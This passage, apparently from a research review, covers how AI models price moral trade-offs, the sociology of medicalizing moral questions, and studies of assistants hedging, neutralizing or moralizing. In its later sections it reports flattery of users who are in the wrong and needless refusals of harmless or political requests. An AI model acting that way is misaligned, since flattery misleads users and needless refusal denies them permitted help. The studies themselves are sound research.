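The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the same approach to newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, ranking people, companies and countries. For pairs of people, one question is "Who do you care about more?" The Center drops refusals from the rankings, though they may be the most interesting responses for research on taboo trade-offs, because many people would also refuse.

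The prices that models put on ordinary burdens are not very stable. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), six models set the payment that would make an inconvenience worth accepting. The average was about €4.60 for an hour's wait and €15 for an hour of hunger, but Claude and GPT-4o set much higher prices than Llama, Gemini or DeepSeek. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single money-based scale can fit all of a model's answers, and reports that the answers are inconsistent with one another. An assistant that quotes a price for something sacred might therefore quote a different one if the user rephrased the question.

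It is also unclear how much these rankings affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found consistent rankings in seven newer models. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts as if for a competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Other models, acting as judges, preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, because when both texts competed for the same outcome but the researchers urged the model to do well on only one, the judges preferred that text 76.8% of the time. But writing a good essay is different from giving advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did match their measured preferences, and advising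 on a health budget is more like advising on donations than writing a competition essay.

An assistant might change how people make these trades even if it has no ranking of its own. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a language model that was instructed not to advocate any value or recommend anything. Their priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal interests and away from values that concern other people. A daughter who talks through her promise with an assistant might give the promise less weight that evening, even if the assistant never mentions money.

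## How medical and therapeutic framing takes questions out of moral debate

An adviser can also make the daughter's promise to her mother seem less binding without putting a price on it, by treating her guilt about breaking it as a symptom of stress. Sociologists have studied this kind of framing since the late 1960s, mostly among doctors and in hospitals and welfare offices.

### Medical and therapeutic categories

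Conrad (1992), in *Medicalization and Social Control*, defines medicalization as the process by which people come to define and treat nonmedical problems as medical ones, usually as illnesses or disorders. It can happen at three levels. At the conceptual level, people only need to use a medical word, as when a newspaper calls heavy gambling an addiction. At the institutional level, an organization adopts a medical approach, and doctors may do little more than decide who qualifies for help. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, is an example. When Conrad wrote, only a physician could certify that someone on Medicare needed care, so officials came to see services for older people in medical terms. At the interactional level, a doctor diagnoses or treats a patient, perhaps by prescribing tranquillizers for an unhappy family life.

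A problem can be medicalized at one level and hardly at all at another. Writers on menopause had generally come to describe it in medical terms, but a Canadian survey found that relatively few women took hormones for it. An AI adviser can't certify or prescribe anything, so it medicalizes problems mainly at the conceptual level, which it can do just by using a medical term.

Therapeutic framing doesn't need a diagnosis. Suppose a man can't sleep after cheating his business partner out of $20,000. A doctor could give him a medical answer by diagnosing insomnia and prescribing pills, and a friend could give him a therapeutic one by telling him to be kinder to himself, without either of them mentioning paying the money back.

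The sociologist Philip Rieff argued in *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966) that feeling well had become a goal in itself, whereas earlier cultures had treated it as a by-product of serving God or the community. Eva Illouz, in *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008), described how the language of therapy spread from the clinic to offices, talk shows and marriages, where people used it to explain their lives to one another.

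In *The Medicalizing of Society*, Zola (1972) explains how a medical label can end debate about a moral question. Illness is undesirable by definition, so once people accept that a behaviour is an illness, they stop asking whether to change it and ask only how and when. If the patient objects, others can say he is too ill to know what is good for him. Zola thought medicine was replacing religion and law as the source of final judgments about how to live, and he blamed a general reliance on experts more than doctors' ambition.

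One of his examples is fluoride in American drinking water. Voters often rejected it in local referendums, until several states passed laws that made fluoridation a public health decision for medical officers. Whether a town may add fluoride to everyone's water is a question about consent as well as a medical question about whether it protects teeth.

Zola admits that he chose his examples selectively and can't prove much of what he says. The histories of addiction and homosexuality, two of his main cases, give a better idea of when he is right.

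### Addiction, from vice to disease

Colonial Americans generally regarded drunkenness as a vice. They thought the drunkard loved drink too much and could stop if he chose. In 1784 the physician Benjamin Rush described habitual drunkenness as a disease, but the temperance movement of the next century treated it as a moral and political problem. The movement's successors won a national ban on alcohol that lasted from 1920 to 1933.

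The disease view spread after the ban ended. Alcoholics Anonymous, founded in 1935, taught that some people cannot drink safely however hard they try, and the American Medical Association recognized alcoholism as an illness in 1956. Employers set up treatment programmes and insurers paid for them. According to Conrad, doctors had little to do with the early stages, and the drinks industry encouraged the disease view. The industry had an interest in doing so because, if alcoholism is a disease, the problem lies in certain drinkers rather than in the product.

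Conrad counts opiate addiction as only partly medicalized, because police and clinics share responsibility for it. Nineteenth-century Americans could buy opium medicines freely, and many became addicted through their doctors. After the Harrison Act of 1914, the federal government prosecuted doctors who supplied addicts. In 1962 the Supreme Court compared addiction to other illnesses and ruled that a state may not punish someone merely for being addicted. Doctors soon began to prescribe methadone as a substitute for heroin, but possessing heroin remained a crime.

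Medical control is not always milder than police control. Conrad cites a 1978 study of public drunkenness in which 77% of the people medical rescue teams dealt with ended up in official processing, compared with 14% of those the police dealt with.

The disease label has weakened the idea that addicts are simply wicked, but it hasn't removed every moral question. Alcoholics Anonymous asks members to list the people they have harmed and make amends to them. A man who spent his family's rent money on alcohol can have a disease and still owe them the money. Zola's argument therefore applies better to a clinic that treats only the craving than to Alcoholics Anonymous, although both call alcoholism an illness.

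### Homosexuality, from sin to diagnosis and out of the manual

Christian churches condemned sex between men as a sin, and governments made it a crime. In England it carried the death penalty until 1861. Later in the nineteenth century, doctors began to describe homosexuality as a condition, often an inborn one. Some homosexuals and reformers welcomed this view, because it seemed unjust to punish people for something they were born with.

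The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, in 1952. The diagnosis brought its own pressure to change. Psychiatrists tried to make patients heterosexual through years of psychoanalysis, and some used drugs or electric shocks. Zola describes popular articles which argued that, because therapy had "improved" some homosexuals, the others had no excuse for refusing it. The articles didn't address whether they wanted to change, or whether they had a right to live as they liked if they harmed nobody.

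In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of gay and straight men who were not in therapy. Experts who read the men's personality tests could not tell which men were gay. Activists such as Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the US government had fired for being gay, argued that psychiatrists were passing moral judgment in medical language. Protesters disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's meetings from 1970, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist addressed his colleagues in a mask because he feared for his career.

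The American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from the list of disorders in its diagnostic manual. Some psychiatrists forced a referendum, and 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair social functioning, and that many gay people were content and lived well. Until 1987, the manual kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation.

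The psychiatrists' decision was partly about what should count as a disorder, which no personality test can determine. Opponents' complaint that a vote can't settle a scientific question therefore addressed only part of the decision. Hooker's evidence undermined the belief that gay men were generally disturbed, and the activists' moral argument made psychiatrists explain why an unusual sexual orientation should count as an illness if it harmed nobody.

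In lectures the year before the vote, Zola said that a medical label keeps people from facing a moral issue squarely, and sometimes from raising it at all. In the case of homosexuality, people did raise it, against the profession that had applied the label. The diagnosis may have helped them, since it appeared in a published manual that an identifiable group of people could change. Removing it didn't settle the moral question. Some churches still called homosexuality a sin, other people defended equal rights, and both sides now had to argue about right and wrong.

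Conrad observes that medical definitions are usually abandoned only after an organized movement challenges them. Such a movement would be harder to start against an AI adviser. A user who gets a therapeutic answer to a moral question has no entry in a diagnostic manual to challenge, and she may not know that thousands of others got the same kind of answer.

### What biological explanations do to blame

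Reformers have often hoped that calling a condition an illness would make people kinder to those who have it. Psychologists have tested this by giving some participants a biological explanation of a mental disorder, such as genes or brain chemistry, and then measuring their attitudes. *The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 such experiments. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) analysed seven experiments on brain-based explanations alone, some of which earlier reviews had included. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

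| Attitude towards people with the disorder | Biological explanations of any kind | Brain-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 (could be chance) |
| Pessimism about recovery | +0.26 | +0.32 |
| Belief that they are dangerous | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Wish to keep a distance | No typical effect | +0.22 |

A drop of 0.32 means that the average person given the biological explanation blamed patients less than about 63% of the comparison group did. The harmful effects are similar in size, though Kvaale and colleagues warn that the result about danger may reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking findings.

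Haslam and Kvaale attribute the pattern to what people infer from a biological cause. An employer who hears that depression is a chemical imbalance may stop thinking a depressed worker is lazy, because she can't control her chemistry. But he may also conclude that she has a permanent defect and will never be reliable. That conclusion is wrong, because chemistry changes and many people recover from depression.

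Loughman and Haslam conclude that brain-based explanations don't reduce blame. The seven experiments they reviewed are too weak to show this, because only four measured blame and the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a modest increase. The correlational studies also found no link with blame, but people who already believe in brain-based causes may differ from others in many ways.

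All seven experiments compared the brain-based explanation with a psychological or social one, such as stress, which may itself make people sympathetic. They therefore can't show how much blame falls when "disease" replaces "vice", and that drop may well be larger than the difference these experiments measured. They also measured attitudes to patients rather than whether participants went on to consider a moral question. The experiments with cost messages come closer to testing that, because they measured moral conviction.

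### Szasz and the difference between good and bad medicalization

In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961), the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that mental illness is a metaphor for "problems in living". He defined a disease as an abnormality of the body, which a pathologist could in principle find, whereas psychiatrists diagnose people by comparing their conduct with social, ethical and legal norms. He concluded that psychiatrists who treat people against their will enforce moral rules while claiming to practise medicine. If researchers did find a brain abnormality behind some condition, Szasz argued, it would be a brain disease that neurologists could treat.

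Critics usually reject his definition. Doctors treated epilepsy and migraine as illnesses long before they understood what happens in the brain, because patients suffered and couldn't function normally. Diagnosing bodily disease also involves values, since doctors don't call a harmless bodily oddity a disease. The psychologist Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder requires both a failure of some natural mechanism and harm to the person, as judged by social standards. On this view, severe depression can be a disorder, but political dissent can't be one merely because the government dislikes it.

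The reply refutes the claim that mental illness doesn't exist, but it doesn't answer much of Szasz's warning, because a psychiatrist can still mistake disapproval for a diagnosis, as many did with homosexuality. Zola thought Szasz's criticism was too narrow, since psychiatrists were only following claims that the whole medical profession made.

A diagnosis can also have a political history and still be good. Conrad describes how a small group of Vietnam veterans worked with psychiatrists to get post-traumatic stress disorder into the diagnostic manual. Psychiatrists had tended to look for the cause of such troubles in a soldier's background, but the new diagnosis attributed them to the war. The veterans got treatment, and the diagnosis drew attention to what war does to people.

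The bioethicist Erik Parens argued in a 2013 essay that people should stop using "medicalization" as an accusation and discuss which forms of it are good. The cases above suggest some criteria. The veterans wanted the diagnosis, it led to help, and they could still ask who had sent them to war. Many gay patients did not want their diagnosis, the treatments hurt them, and the label discouraged people from asking whether anything was wrong.

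Medical language can also lead people to make moral judgments. Conrad distinguishes medicalization from "healthicization", in which people trace a disease such as heart disease to lifestyle and then treat a healthy lifestyle as a duty. The students who thought less of people for eating fatty food did something similar. An adviser that answers in terms of health may therefore leave the user feeling guilty about her diet without addressing her promise.

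### Religion in assistants' everyday advice

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 everyday questions. The questions didn't mention religion, but the researchers thought it could be relevant to the answers, as in "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" Another model checked each answer for references to religious ideas, practices or leaders, counting even passing mentions.

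On average, about 8% of the answers referred to religion. The researchers had asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to such questions to do so, and the typical rating was "maybe". Wingate and colleagues report that models left religion out most often in practical matters such as grief, marriage, family conflict and addiction. Their paper is inconsistent about grief, which it lists once among the topics with the higher scores and once among those with the lowest.

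The 8% comes from the 150 questions, out of 343, that the researchers kept because they showed the greatest mismatch between the survey and the models, so a large gap was guaranteed. Most of the original 343 had also passed a filter that kept only questions for which religion would probably belong in a strong answer, so the 8% isn't an estimate for everyday questions in general. A better figure is the correlation of 0.26 between people's expectations and the models' behaviour across all 343 questions, which means models were only slightly more likely to mention religion when people expected it more.

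The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people". Someone may expect a neighbour to suggest prayer but not want software to suggest it.

The study's main limitation for the question of moral debate is that it scored religion and not morality. When a user asked what to do after making many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 advised sorting them into things to fix, people to apologize to and things that can't be changed. It explained that a good apology names what you did and makes no excuses. Wingate and colleagues scored this answer as having no religious content, although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" among others, and they say it misses traditions of confession and forgiveness. But apologizing and repairing harm are moral matters, so the answer addressed the moral side of the question without religion. Advice that doesn't address a moral question,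 such as meditating for stress, could also score as religious, because Wingate and colleagues count meditation as a religious practice.

Wingate and colleagues suggest that training and safety policies may favour "secular, therapeutic, or procedural advice". This is a guess about the cause, and they did not count therapeutic answers. They don't interpret the omission of religion as hostility to it, and a companion study supports that reading. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) reports that the study asked 20 models about people changing their religion. The models were generally warmer about joining Catholicism or Sikhism than about leaving them, and warmer about leaving atheism than about adopting it. A model can therefore favour some religions when a user raises the subject and still leave religion out of advice about a marriage.

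### What "look after yourself" adds and omits

Indirect evidence suggests that assistants often sound like therapists. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as writing emails and drifted into talking about their relationships and distress. Some had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it. Participants valued being able to talk without judgment, but the researchers also describe one-sided validation, which can include flattering a user who is in the wrong.

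In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found that Reddit users described validation and reflective questions in their emotional support conversations with chatbots. Some of these users also brought moral and spiritual questions to chatbots. A moral conflict may therefore come up in a conversation that already resembles therapy.

Neither study measured how often assistants answer moral conflicts in therapeutic terms. Both looked at people who had sought emotional support, so a supportive tone is unsurprising. A direct test would use conflicts in which the user owes another person something, such as repayment of a debt or a promised favor, and count the answers that discuss the user's feelings but never mention the obligation.

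In the care-home case, a therapeutic adviser might say, "Look after yourself. You can't care for anyone if you burn out, so limit yourself to two evenings a week, and don't decide out of guilt."

Some of this is valuable, and the answers about duty, money and clinical need all left it out. The daughter's health matters as much as anyone else's, so there is a moral reason to protect it as well as a medical one. If she believes that a good daughter never rests, she may need to hear that her duty has limits. Exhaustion also makes her worse at looking after her mother and more likely to crash on the drive home. If she is depressed, a doctor can help, and a medical assessment of her mother might qualify the family for paid care at home.

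But if she visits on only two evenings, her mother may forget to eat on the others. The advice sounds like a health measure, yet it also divides a burden among the daughter, her mother and her brother. The adviser hasn't asked what any of them would consider fair or mentioned the mother's wish to stay in her flat.

Whether the advice about guilt is right depends on what the guilt is about, which an adviser can't know without asking. If the daughter has done all she reasonably could and feels guilty because her mother is growing old, the guilt doesn't point to anything she should do differently. But if she feels guilty because she is about to break a promise never to move her mother without her consent, the guilt does point to something she should do differently.

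Therapeutic framing can also hide the mother's side. Zola recalls a conference on homes for the aged where a social worker described a dying man of 81 who believed that someone was systematically stealing his money, clothes and mementos. The man thought that once everything was gone he would die, leaving no evidence that he had ever lived. The participants discussed his mental state and the available therapies. Zola admits that he too failed to notice how well the delusion described what was happening to the man. If the daughter's mother says that a care home will take everything from her, a doctor should check her memory, but she may also be right about what she stands to lose.

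Zola also quotes an American welfare administrator who wanted a professional programme to help poor people with their "social and emotional adjustment to economic dependency". The programme would have treated their distress without addressing the causes of their poverty. An assistant that teaches the daughter to cope with her evenings of driving may similarly help her adjust to a shortage of home care that voters could change. But she needs sleep sooner than a vote could help her, so an adviser could reasonably begin with her exhaustion and then ask what she has promised her mother and what her brother is prepared to do.

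## How language-model assistants hedge, moralize or neutralize contested questions

An assistant can leave out the moral side of a question without bringing up money or therapy, by giving only practical advice. It can also describe a moral disagreement without taking a position, or lecture someone who asked only for a recipe. Developers have written rules about some of these behaviors. Researchers have tested which side assistants take on hundreds of political questions, but have rarely checked how assistants categorize those questions.

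### Three answers about meat

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should stop eating meat.

In this answer, the assistant hedges by raising the moral question but giving no verdict: "People disagree about this. Some think it's wrong to kill animals when there is other food, and others think it's fine if the animals had good lives. It comes down to your own values."

"There's no need to stop. Lean meat is a good source of protein and iron, so have it two or three times a week and go easy on the bacon." Here the assistant neutralizes the question. It gives a clear verdict but treats eating meat only as a matter of his own health, leaving out any effect on others.

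An assistant is moralizing if it tells a user, "You know what happens in slaughterhouses. If you cared about animals at all, you'd have stopped years ago." It is pressing a moral judgment on the user and shaming them for not sharing it.

A reader can code an answer by asking three questions about it.

| | Does it mention a moral reason? | Does it give a verdict? | Does it press a moral judgment on the user? |
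|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Either | No | No |
| Neutralizing | No | Either | No |
| Moralizing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer can hedge and neutralize at once, for instance by listing the health benefits and risks of meat and leaving the choice to the user. It can also avoid hedging, moralizing and neutralizing altogether. An assistant might say that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong because the animals suffer a great deal to give people a small pleasure, and then explain why some people disagree. That is a moral judgment, but the assistant gives reasons and the user asked for it. The same answer would be a lecture if the user had asked for a chilli recipe, so coders need to see the question as well as the answer.

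### What developers tell their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, came close to requiring hedging. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the spec's default behaviours, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

OpenAI loosened this in February 2025. The new version stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asked the model to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

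The same version discouraged lecturing. In one of its examples, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the assistant helps a user start a tobacco company without judgment or unprompted ethical questions. Smoking is the standard example of moralization, yet OpenAI's example treats founding a tobacco company as an ordinary business matter. The rule spares founders who have already thought about lung cancer an unnecessary reminder, but it also applies to founders who haven't. A ban on lectures can therefore become an instruction to neutralize moral questions, unless the developer also explains how to mention a moral consideration briefly.

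OpenAI (2025) later said that it writes such defaults down to make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Without them, a model could in theory still work out how to stay politically neutral while helping a user explore ideas. Users and developers can override the defaults.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and take care in its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may now take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach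 questions objectively. The model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that is especially relevant to moral questions. It says that a user might later regret sending an angry email, or might recognize that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can bring up such considerations "when appropriate", but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

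This would let the model ask the daughter about her promise before she signs a contract with a care home. But the passage justifies the question by what she would want to consider, and doesn't mention what she owes her mother. If the promise wouldn't matter to her even on reflection, the model would need another reason to raise it. The value of care may provide one, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

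Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes Claude's character. Still, the constitution, published in January 2026, includes fairly specific advice about contested questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer political opinions, much as a professional who serves the public would. But Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. It lists needless warnings and lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

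Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be balanced on political questions and to avoid lecturing, though they describe their aims differently. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle politics, notes that Anthropic aims for "political even handedness" and OpenAI for "objectivity". Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposite sides of a political dispute and checks whether the model helps with both equally. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that OpenAI's 2025 evaluation focused on whether ChatGPT expresses political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side, but that the company never defined "bias". Both tests may miss depoliticization, since an assistant that treated abortion as a purely medical matter for every user could do well on each.

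The developer writes a general rule for deciding which questions are contested, and the model applies it in each conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that one line of its Model Spec, which says the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", could be interpreted in many ways. OpenAI has also said that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality, but deciding which questions deserve balance is partly a moral judgment. Few people would want a balanced answer about whether slavery was wrong. Many families disagree about whether to eat meat, but the issue divides few political parties, so a model could reasonably treat it either as a contested question or as an ordinary request for advice about food.

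### Training and caution about offence

Training can create or remove a habit of hedging. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. It began to use "must" and "should" much more often. On 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice, its share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. These figures come from the model's own scoring. When a larger model rescored the answers, the fall was smaller, at 10.6 points.

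The model's answers became firmer, but its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%. Developers can apparently reduce hedging without improving a model's moral judgment.

Caution about offence is easiest to see when an assistant hedges on only one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. When asked to criticize Christianity, the model gave a long list of charges, such as covering up abuse and encouraging sexual shame. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion, offered narrower criticisms and reminded the user not to condemn Muslims as people.

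Phan and colleagues scored models on many such pairs for whether the rhetoric was similar on both sides and whether the answers were helpful. A model that hedges on everything does well on the first score and badly on the second, while a model that agrees with whatever the prompt suggests does the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for similar rhetoric and 76% for helpfulness. Training a small model on about 1,000 prompts with rewards for both raised its similarity score from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Using either reward alone pushed a model towards either hedging or agreeing with the prompt.

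The rhetoric score counts any asymmetry as bias, which is debatable. Muslims are a minority in the United States, so an assistant might have a good reason to be more careful with a sweeping attack on their religion. The score also combines 38 techniques, such as selective caveats and loaded descriptions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from moralizing.

### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

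For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. Most of the proposals came from popular online voter guides. The researchers combined each one with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a social media caption. Each prompt had three versions, which described the proposal as a good idea, described it as a bad idea, or did neither. The models produced 148,302 texts.

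Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as wholly or mostly for the proposal, neutral or mixed, mostly or wholly against it, or a refusal. The table covers the prompts that did not describe the proposal as good or bad. It shows the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts got the same label.

| Model | Wholly for | Mostly for | Neutral or mixed | No label reached half |
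|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposal, but the prompts may explain this. One of the study's "neutral" prompts asks for an essay arguing that Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites one side. Grok's 50 issues may therefore show that it followed instructions, whereas GPT seems to have added the other side even when a prompt hadn't asked for it. Users can easily override this default. GPT supported the proposal 83% of the time when a prompt explicitly called it a good idea, and opposed it 98% of the time when a prompt called it a bad one.

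Averages can also make a model look more moderate than it is. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 neutral or mixed, and refused 3 times. Its average score was −0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, which looks like mild opposition, but 49 of its 77 responses took a side. The other models averaged +0.83.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, thinks most of the companies want fairly neutral and inoffensive texts. That explanation fits the results for GPT better than those for the other chatbots. The results are provisional because the planned check of 540 labels by two human coders isn't finished. Each prompt started a new conversation, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chatbot has access to a user's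 history.

The most important detail for categorization is that the neutral label covers text that is "descriptive, explanatory, unclear, or roughly balanced". A text on asylum that weighs what Sweden owes refugees against what it owes its own citizens could get this label, and so could one that explains only how long applications take, although the first hedges on a moral question and the second neutralizes it.

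### Policies that already exist

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour existing policies. In one of their dilemmas, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

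Researchers wrote 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each policy once as new and once as existing. In 28,800 answers, six chatbots backed existing policies about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers.

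Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a rule takes work and its existence suggests that someone once thought it worthwhile. Another experiment, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), removed both reasons by making switching free and stating that the labels were random. Several of the status quo effects it measured were small. Chatbots may therefore treat "existing" partly as information about a policy's merits, though the two experiments used different tasks.

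Even a reasonable preference for the status quo slows moral change, because the practices people come to condemn are usually ones that already exist. In 1960, an adviser with this preference would probably have told an employer to keep letting staff smoke at their desks. But the preference doesn't appear everywhere. When the Waterloo team asked for recipes, 40% of the suggestions were vegetarian or vegan, and the team saw no strong sign of a status quo bias. That figure doesn't show whether the chatbot mentioned animals when it suggested those dishes.

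### How the user's wording changes the answer

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, September 2026) tested how ten models respond to politically loaded wording. It covered ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One test used pairs of questions that asked the same thing in different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".

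Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that uses those terms. Open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The terms aren't exact synonyms, since "illegal" implies wrongdoing, but a user who picks up the word from a newspaper may not intend to take a side. Models also moved towards a user's politics when a short biography called the user liberal or conservative.

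In another test, the researchers changed the premise of the question, and the answers moved by 1.14 points. One question about immigration began with pressure on public services, and another began with immigrants' contributions to economic growth. The two premises favour opposite sides, but both treat immigration as a practical matter. A researcher could use the same design to compare a premise about growth with one about what a country owes refugees, and check whether the model's answer mentions obligations in both cases.

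Wording affects practical advice too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that seven models gave riskier or safer advice depending on whether the prompt described the same odds as gains or losses. In the three models the researchers tested further, the effect was just as large when they rewrote the fixed prompts in a conversational style.

These results suggest that the daughter might get a different kind of answer if she asked "What does a good care home cost?" than if she asked "Am I abandoning my mother?" Users often choose such wording without much thought. If the assistant follows her wording, she unknowingly chooses the category too.

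### Too little moral comment and too much

When someone asks about a personal conflict, the assistant gets only one side. Myra Cheng and colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT, partly from posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave models the same conflicts from each person's point of view. In 2025 they reported that, in 48% of cases, the eleven models they tested told both people they weren't in the wrong.

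The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained flattered users 45% of the time before training and 44% afterwards, even though the training removed most of its hedging. Showing the model four well-chosen examples reduced the flattery to 27% but made the model much more likely to accept the assumptions in a user's question. For instance, a man might ask how to stop his sister being "so dramatic" about the $2,000 he owes her. An assistant that offers tips for calming her down has accepted that her temperament is the problem and ignored the debt.

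Accepting his question in this way neutralizes it. Telling him he did nothing wrong is instead a moral verdict, though probably a mistaken one. Both responses leave out the criticism a good friend would offer.

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,604 people in 2025. Participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better. Training on such ratings will tend to make assistants more flattering. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and Anthropic later trained Claude to flatter people less when they ask about relationships.

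In 2023 users complained more about the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. That year, researchers published XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused more than a third of them. Some models also avoided political questions. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked models to choose between two positions on disputed American issues, and Claude Opus 4 declined 38% of the time on abortion, 69% on sanctuary cities and 83% on gun control. It declined far less often when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, so it wasn't following a firm rule about which topics to avoid.

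Refusals made up only 0.9% of the Swedish texts in 2026. This isn't a direct comparison, because writing a speech for a user differs from stating one's own position. But together with the new rules against lecturing, it suggests that needless caution has decreased. It is less certain whether unrequested moral remarks have become rarer in everyday advice, since no study seems to have counted them year by year. They still occur, for example in the rare but recent conversations where Claude labelled people's partners "toxic" and in GPT-5.5's reminder about Muslims.

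### Counting sides and counting categories

Many audits force a model to agree or disagree, which can hide hedging. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested this format in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and asked whether the models agreed that "they should" or "they should not" do it. Small open-weight models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time when the statement said "they should" and 77% when it said "they should not".

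People who then read a sample of the answers confirmed that the models were inconsistent, but found that the agree-or-disagree labels overstated real endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the answers they coded, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision. An AI judge didn't solve the problem, because it also sorted abstentions into yes or no. Audits that use a model to label thousands of texts may therefore miss some of the hedging they are meant to count.

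Neutralizing gets even less attention. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a text can influence readers through its framing, including its moral evaluations, as well as through the side it takes. A text in favour of longer prison sentences could emphasize victims or public order, for example. Their labels record only the side. The Waterloo team sorted answers into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured positions on a scale. The study of religion in everyday advice comes closer because it checked whether religion appeared in answers when the user hadn't mentioned it, but it didn't count moral considerations.

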